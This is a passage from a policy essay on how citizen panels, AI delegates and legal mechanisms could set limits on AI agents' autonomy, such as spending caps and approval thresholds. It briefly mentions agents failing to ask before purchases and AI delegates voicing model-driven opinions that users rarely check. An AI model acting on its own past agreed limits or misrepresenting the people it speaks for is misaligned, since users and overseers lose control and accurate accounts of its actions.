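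*Rules tied to measured triggers*, such as the cap formula, adjust without a new panel, but they depend on accurate measurement. With 10,000 purchases a month, an error rate of 0.2 percent has a margin of error of about 0.09 percentage points. Even if the agent didn't change, the measured rate could be 0.11 percent one month and 0.29 percent the next, which would lower the cap from about $90 to about $35. A regulator could average the figures over six months, but the rule would then respond slowly to a real deterioration. The company also has a reason to keep the reported rate low, for instance by making mistakes tedious to report, so the regulator would need to check its own random sample of purchases.

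*Standing panels* can deal with developments that no trigger covers, such as agents that start buying from other agents. But the Dallas follow-up suggests that members forget much of what they learn, and companies would have time to lobby them. Staggered terms like East Belgium's would limit both problems. Even so, at the current rate reported by METR, the length of tasks agents can complete would more than triple in the six months between intakes.

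A workable system would probably use all of these. A panel could fix a short list of actions that always need a person, set triggers for routine spending, and leave unexpected questions to a standing panel. It could also make tightening easier than loosening, so that a rising error rate lowered the cap automatically but a falling one raised it only after a review. The reason is that users could lose money they can't recover if the cap is too high, but would lose only some time if it is too low for three months. The evidence on approval suggests that, for the most serious actions, a tighter rule should block the agent rather than add another approval request.

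### AI delegates and simulated panels

If people can't deliberate fast enough, AI systems might do it for them. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examines 50 uses of AI in public participation across 22 countries. Most of the common uses are modest, such as translation and summarising what people have written, but the report also lists simulation as an application. An AI delegate interviews a real person and then speaks for her. Researchers instead generate a simulated participant's views from survey data or an invented life story, so it doesn't speak for any particular person.

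Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested delegates with 746 Americans in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each participant helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion, by sending a delegate to one, and by giving views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part in person, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single model. On a longer questionnaire, delegates closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part in person, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness.

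These results are less favourable to delegates than they sound. Nobody in the study deliberated with another human, because even in the "in person" version the participant's four discussion partners were all AI agents. Dividing a budget is also much simpler than writing a rule. When Anthis and colleagues let agents write rules in 1,000 simulated deliberations, the agents agreed so readily that the discussions ended at the first opportunity, so the researchers switched to budgets to get some lasting disagreement. A limit on AI agents is controversial because people want different things from it, but delegates that settle at once are likely to produce the sort of statement nobody objects to.

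Delegates also raise a new fairness problem. In 5,947 further simulated discussions, agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write at length, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four models from other developers. People who knew how to instruct a delegate would therefore have more say than others. An organiser could fix the length of messages and rotate the speaking order, but it would be harder to justify having Claude represent the citizens on a panel about Claude's own autonomy.

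*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user's agent keeps notes on the user's views and joins debates by itself. The agents' opinions resembled each other more when they worked from their notes (an average similarity of 0.745) than when they had interviewed the user about the topic (0.649), although only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. This suggests that the opinions came partly from the models rather than the users.

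Users could correct anything an agent wrote for them, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the low figure resembles the approval data from programmers. Delegates may therefore not solve the problem of oversight, because a panel of them would depend on users checking what agents do in their name, which people seem to neglect.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that delegates could also consider evidence that companies and governments can't share with the public, but they didn't test this. A delegate might read Anthropic's redacted material and vote based on it. The person it represented would then be deferring blindly to her own software, in Lafont's terms, because she couldn't know why it had voted that way or whether she would have agreed.

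A simulated panel has an even weaker claim to set limits on AI agents. It couldn't authorise one even if it predicted a human panel's answer perfectly. Exit polls often predict elections accurately, but no country uses them to appoint its government. A legislature could pass a law giving effect to a simulated panel's output, but the authority would come entirely from the legislature. With a simulated panel, no citizen would have a chance of being selected, and nobody could question the members about their reasons. Low and colleagues point out that the people being simulated have no way to see, sanction or correct what a simulation attributes to them.

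Delegates are easier to defend, since a person can knowingly appoint and dismiss one, as shareholders do with proxies. That could justify using them to advise. For a binding decision, organisers would have to show that people had read and confirmed what their delegates agreed to, and this checking would take up much of the time saved. Anthis and colleagues recommend using delegates to amplify human input, not replace it.

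AI that helps human members deliberate is a more promising remedy for slowness. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a Finnish experiment from spring 2026 with about 400 university students. The experiment randomly varied whether AI helped the students learn about the subject and whether it helped combine their views, so it can separate the effects of two uses that most trials mix together.

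Simulations could be useful before a panel meets. An organiser could test a draft briefing on a few hundred simulated participants to look for confusing passages or objections the experts missed. A regulator with a standing panel could use a simulation to identify which of last year's rules members might now want to reopen. Whoever runs the simulation should publish its forecast before the human panel votes, so that outsiders can compare it with the result.

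## Proposals to give panels power over AI developers

Ordinary people have advised Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, but each company remained free to ignore the advice. Several recent proposals would reduce that freedom, some much more than others. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for comparing them, the Democracy Levels framework. It grades how far an authority that could decide alone, such as a company or a regulator, has handed a decision over to a democratic process. The idea comes from the automation levels for self-driving cars, which describe control passing from the driver to the software.

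### How much power a company hands over

The examples in the last column are invented:

| Level | What the democratic process does | When a shopping agent must ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Unilateral | Nothing. The authority decides alone. | The company sets a threshold of €200. |
| 1. Inform | It gives advice, when the authority wants it and on a question the authority chose. | A panel recommends a "low" threshold, and the company decides what that means. |
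| 2. Specify | It writes a usable rule, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under criteria or a procedure fixed beforehand. | The panel writes "€20". The company may object only on grounds it listed before the panel met. |
| 3. Bind | It makes a decision that the authority can't veto, if the decision is feasible and within the panel's remit. | The threshold is €20. |
| 4. Initiate | Binding processes start automatically when a set condition arises. | Any plan to raise the threshold triggers a new panel. |
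| 5. Metagovernance | Democratic bodies that check each other also decide when and how such processes run. | These bodies decide what triggers a panel. |

An advisory panel is at level 1. At level 2 the company holds a veto, and at level 3 the panel decides. A panel that can itself veto increases in autonomy is closest to level 4, but with a narrow remit.

A level means little unless it is clear which decisions it applies to. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts and level 1 for its advice on wider policy. Meta's forums and Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public constitution are also at level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by fixing in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's statements.

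A higher level isn't always better, because a company can bind itself to a badly made decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, whether outsiders trust it, and whether the authority can bind itself technically as well as legally. Technical binding matters for agents because training can fail. If a company trains its agent to ask before spending €20 and the agent doesn't ask, a check in the payment software would still stop the purchase.

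They think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when the decision burdens third parties who can't easily opt out and has effects large enough to justify the process. An agent's freedom to email strangers fits this description better than its spending cap does, since a user who dislikes the cap can often change it or switch products.

### A worldwide consultation through chatbots

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore would prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, but doubts there is time. She proposes three tiers that run at different speeds. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them and what it should never do. Models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI that shows where regions disagree. People would then discuss the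 draft in live online groups with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

The companies would run and pay for the consultation, governments would fund the assemblies, and the UN would convene the final assembly. The consultation is technically plausible because ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Anthropic had already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week.

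The result would not be binding, which puts the scheme at level 1. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners have cited for decades. There would be no formal appeal, although people who disliked the chatbots' draft could argue for changes in the later tiers.

Landemore expects that a state or company that stayed out would lose access to joint safety research and preferential chip supplies, along with some diplomatic credibility. But other countries would struggle to punish the United States by withholding research or chips, because it is home to the leading designer of AI chips and several of the leading AI developers.

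The consultation would also reach only chatbot users. A billion users is about one person in eight, and many of the rest will have to deal with other people's agents. Landemore accepts that this limits the draft's legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected the mistake. However, those constitutions set up parliaments that could eventually extend the vote. A draft written by chatbots would create no such institution, so any correction would depend on companies and governments holding the later tiers.

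### A witness to a slowdown

A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) suggested a more specific use for a global assembly. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower improvement of AI models and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's chief executive agreed within hours and made the same promise.

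Landemore and Tang argue that an agreement among AI companies would not be enough to slow them down. The companies are racing each other within a larger race between the United States and China, and American companies and officials cite the larger race as a reason not to regulate the smaller one. Landemore and Tang compare both races to the stag hunt in game theory, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, so one goes after a hare only when he expects the others to leave.

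An invented set of payoffs for one developer shows how the argument works:

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

If the developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when:

4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3

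Nobody has to force the developer, but it needs to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival. Landemore and Tang conclude that assurance is missing, and that it requires verification and a witness every side believes. The evaluators could provide the verification, but the developers choose them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so their word won't reassure a rival government. An assembly that represented humanity's diversity and was independent of both companies and governments might reassure it.

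The result may not hold when there are many rivals. With five, each 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, which is below the two-thirds needed. The result also depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, which no witness can solve because racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

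The US president seems to see the race roughly that way. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown and quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the five polls Hendrix compares, which all worded the question differently, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly might make racing politically riskier even if it couldn't change what politicians believe about China.

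Such an assembly would struggle to find independent funding. Money from AI companies would discredit it, and the UN's largest contributions come from the two governments the assembly would be watching. A witness also can't punish anyone. If the assembly reported that one company had stopped cooperating, the others might start racing too. As a witness, the assembly would be at level 1. To set the pace itself, as the essay's title suggests, it would need level 3, which requires governments and companies willing to be bound by its decisions.

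The stag hunt is a poor model for everyday limits on agents. Suppose companies agreed that their agents would ask before each purchase. Even if every other company kept the agreement, one company might do better by breaking it, because an agent that didn't ask could attract impatient customers. Companies in that position need a rule with penalties.

### A council that chooses constitutions

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes giving a citizen panel power over AI developers through US government contracts. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three constitutions of the kind that Anthropic uses to train Claude. AI companies, research organisations and any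 member of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. A company would have to train its model on one of the three chosen constitutions to win federal contracts that carried this condition.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would help prepare the briefing and assess how models trained on each constitution behave. If AI's capabilities outgrew a constitution within the two years, CAISI could recall the Council and suggest amendments.

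This proposal would give a panel the most power of any recent one. The Council's choice would bind federal buyers, and a new Council would revisit it every two years, which is roughly level 4 within a narrow domain. Companies could refuse and lose the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so. He also expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the same standard. His sketch has no appeals procedure, though a later Council could amend or replace an earlier one's choice.

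The choice of three constitutions weakens the limit considerably. Suppose one requires agents to get approval for every purchase, another for purchases over $50, and the last for none. A company that wants to give its agent more freedom will pick the last, so the loosest constitution sets the effective limit. Companies can also submit their own constitutions, and if the Council chose Anthropic's, Anthropic wouldn't have to change anything. Frazier also leaves companies free to train other models differently, so a company wouldn't have to give shoppers the model it sold to the government. He acknowledges that the details may contain fatal flaws. If the Council set a minimum set of restrictions on autonomy that every constitution had to include, companies couldn't avoid those restrictions by picking the loosest constitution.

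### A place at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track campaigns for public deliberation to have a formal role in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks the Dialogue's leaders to create "docking points" where they would hear and consider evidence from deliberations around the world. The campaign's submission to the UN, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), suggests early input to the agenda and slots in the main programme. It also asks the Dialogue to track how public input shaped its discussions and to involve affected communities in checking whether commitments are kept.

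So far the campaign has had the chance to present its proposals. It launched its white paper at an official side event, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, and held a session at the Palais des Nations the day after the Dialogue ended. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) counts 180 attendees for that whole day, 19 of them representing governments. The report describes docking points and hundreds of community assemblies as aims. In May, the campaign was still raising money and drafting partnership agreements, according to Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026). By September, the campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, listed workshops to design a toolkit for assemblies and about 30 supporting organisations.

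CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists "multistakeholder engagement" among the themes of the official summary, but this can involve only companies and charities, with no citizens chosen by lottery. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

Even with docking points, the campaign would remain at level 1. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, so citizens would be advising a body that can't issue binding orders. Communities and outside funders would run and pay for the assemblies. Governments could ignore results they disliked, so nobody would need a right of appeal.

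Many of these events also wouldn't be deliberative panels. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes three formats, from short community conversations to formal citizens' assemblies. Open community meetings could collect complaints from people who receive agents' messages in countries that no developer has consulted, but they couldn't measure how common those complaints are. The Global Citizens' Assembly is a better model for that. It selected 100 people by lottery for the COP30 climate talks and gave them more than 40 hours to learn.

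Davies's clearest example of influence comes from a national government. In 2025, the UK's Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI with more than 1,000 students, which Davies says led it to change its standards for AI in schools. Unlike the UN Dialogue, which controls no standards, the department controlled the ones it was asking about.

### Lawful routes to a binding limit

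A panel has no legal authority of its own, so it can limit AI developers only through an institution that has it. The mildest way is to require a regulator to consult a panel and respond to it. American agencies already have to respond to significant public comments on a proposed rule, and a court can strike the rule down if they don't. A law could go further, to level 2, by requiring the regulator to adopt a panel's limit unless it gave reasons from a fixed list.

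Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the regulator could be required to ask a panel how much autonomy is acceptable. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might help a shopkeeper harmed by an agent, with or without a panel. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it offers little basis for enforcing a panel's limit.

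Giving an American panel the final decision would be harder. Under the US Constitution, people who hold a continuing federal office with significant power must be appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department. Members of Frazier's Council would be chosen by lottery, so the Council could face a legal challenge. A department head could formally adopt the Council's decision, but could also reject it.

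Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* counts ten European citizens' panels, involving about 2,000 randomly selected people, organised first by the EU institutions together and later by the Commission. The Commission could convene a panel on agents and use its advice when interpreting the AI Act. But its fines enforce duties already in the Act, so it couldn't fine a company for exceeding a panel's €20 threshold unless that threshold followed from an existing duty or EU legislators added it.

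Public bodies can set procurement conditions without waiting for Congress or the EU to act. Snohomish County could refuse to buy any AI system that lacks the human review its assembly asked for. A supplier that thought the condition unlawful could challenge it as it would the terms of any other tender, and a company that didn't want the county's business could ignore it. The limit would then apply only to the AI agents the county itself uses.

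A company can also bind itself, for example by publishing a promise to follow a panel's decision on one default setting for two years. If it broke the promise while still advertising it, American regulators could pursue it for deceiving customers. But it could usually withdraw the promise for the future unless it had given an outside body, such as a trust, the right to enforce it. Shareholders may object to giving up control. Ovadya and colleagues reply that public trust may become valuable enough to justify doing so commercially. A commitment made for that reason is least reliable when obeying the panel is expensive.

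A statute can bind companies that don't volunteer to follow a panel's limits. Tang's own website describes a close precedent in Taiwan, where deepfake adverts impersonating Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were costing people millions of dollars. Organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers and drew 447 people by lottery from the thousands who volunteered, so that the panel matched the population. In 44 online rooms, the members worked out three measures: labels on unsigned adverts, liability for platforms whose unsolicited deepfakes cause losses, and slower connections for services that don't comply. Eighty-five percent agreed, and the law passed with support from several parties. Few politicians want to defend fraud, so a limit on a popular shopping agent would be harder to pass. Still, the panel's proposals put duties on technology companies, as a panel on agents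 would want to do.

The United States has no national referendum, but California's voters can pass a law by ballot initiative, and the legislature generally can't change it without their consent. A panel could draft a limit on agents for campaigners to put on the ballot. According to Transformer, none of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so this route would stay open if one passed. Companies could still outspend the measure's supporters in the campaign or challenge it in court.

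### Capture, parliaments, borders and delay

Random selection makes it hard to pack a panel with allies, and *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* presents this as protection against capture. It proposes parallel juries on safety, economic change, rights and global resources, with another jury to settle conflicts and a public record of every hearing. But a company can still influence the question, the briefing or the summary. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises OpenAI's 2023 grant programme as too "anodyne", because it invited polite discussion of questions that AI companies would rather not deal with themselves. Frazier would let industry experts help write the Council's training materials, which would give industry a similar way to influence the panel.

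Landemore's consultation is the most exposed to company influence, since companies would ask the questions and their models would write up the answers. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with survey data from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. She suggests that several models should debate the draft publicly, that humans should correct it later, and that the UN should make sure the companies don't end up owning the process. Several models from a handful of companies could easily share a bias towards using more AI, so the human tiers would have to do most of the correcting.

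A panel might also clash with an elected legislature. Frazier argues that Congress is too distrusted to choose values for AI, and that many Americans would automatically reject whatever it chose. He points out that Americans created new democratic institutions during earlier upheavals, including the referendum and the direct election of senators. That is a good argument for letting Congress create a Council, but not for preventing Congress from overruling it, because people who distrust politicians may not trust 100 strangers either. If a company had bound itself to a panel's decisions and a legislature later passed a conflicting law, the company would have to obey the law.

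National borders are a problem for both the Council and any state ballot. One hundred Americans would be choosing values for models that people also use in Nairobi and Jakarta. Ovadya and colleagues see this as a reason to hold panels inside companies, which can consult people across countries that no single government has jurisdiction over. Davies prefers a global minimum, with other decisions left to the lowest level that can reasonably make them. For agents, a worldwide rule could require them to identify themselves to strangers, while each country could set its own spending thresholds. This division is sensible, but the UN Dialogue has no power to impose even the minimum.

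Ovadya and colleagues accept that democratic processes can be very slow but think investment can speed them up. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* also favours setting limits for emergencies in advance. The alternatives aren't quick either. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, twice the length of a nine-month assembly. Frazier's Council would need its three-month briefing before choosing anything, but CAISI could then recall 100 people who already knew the subject.
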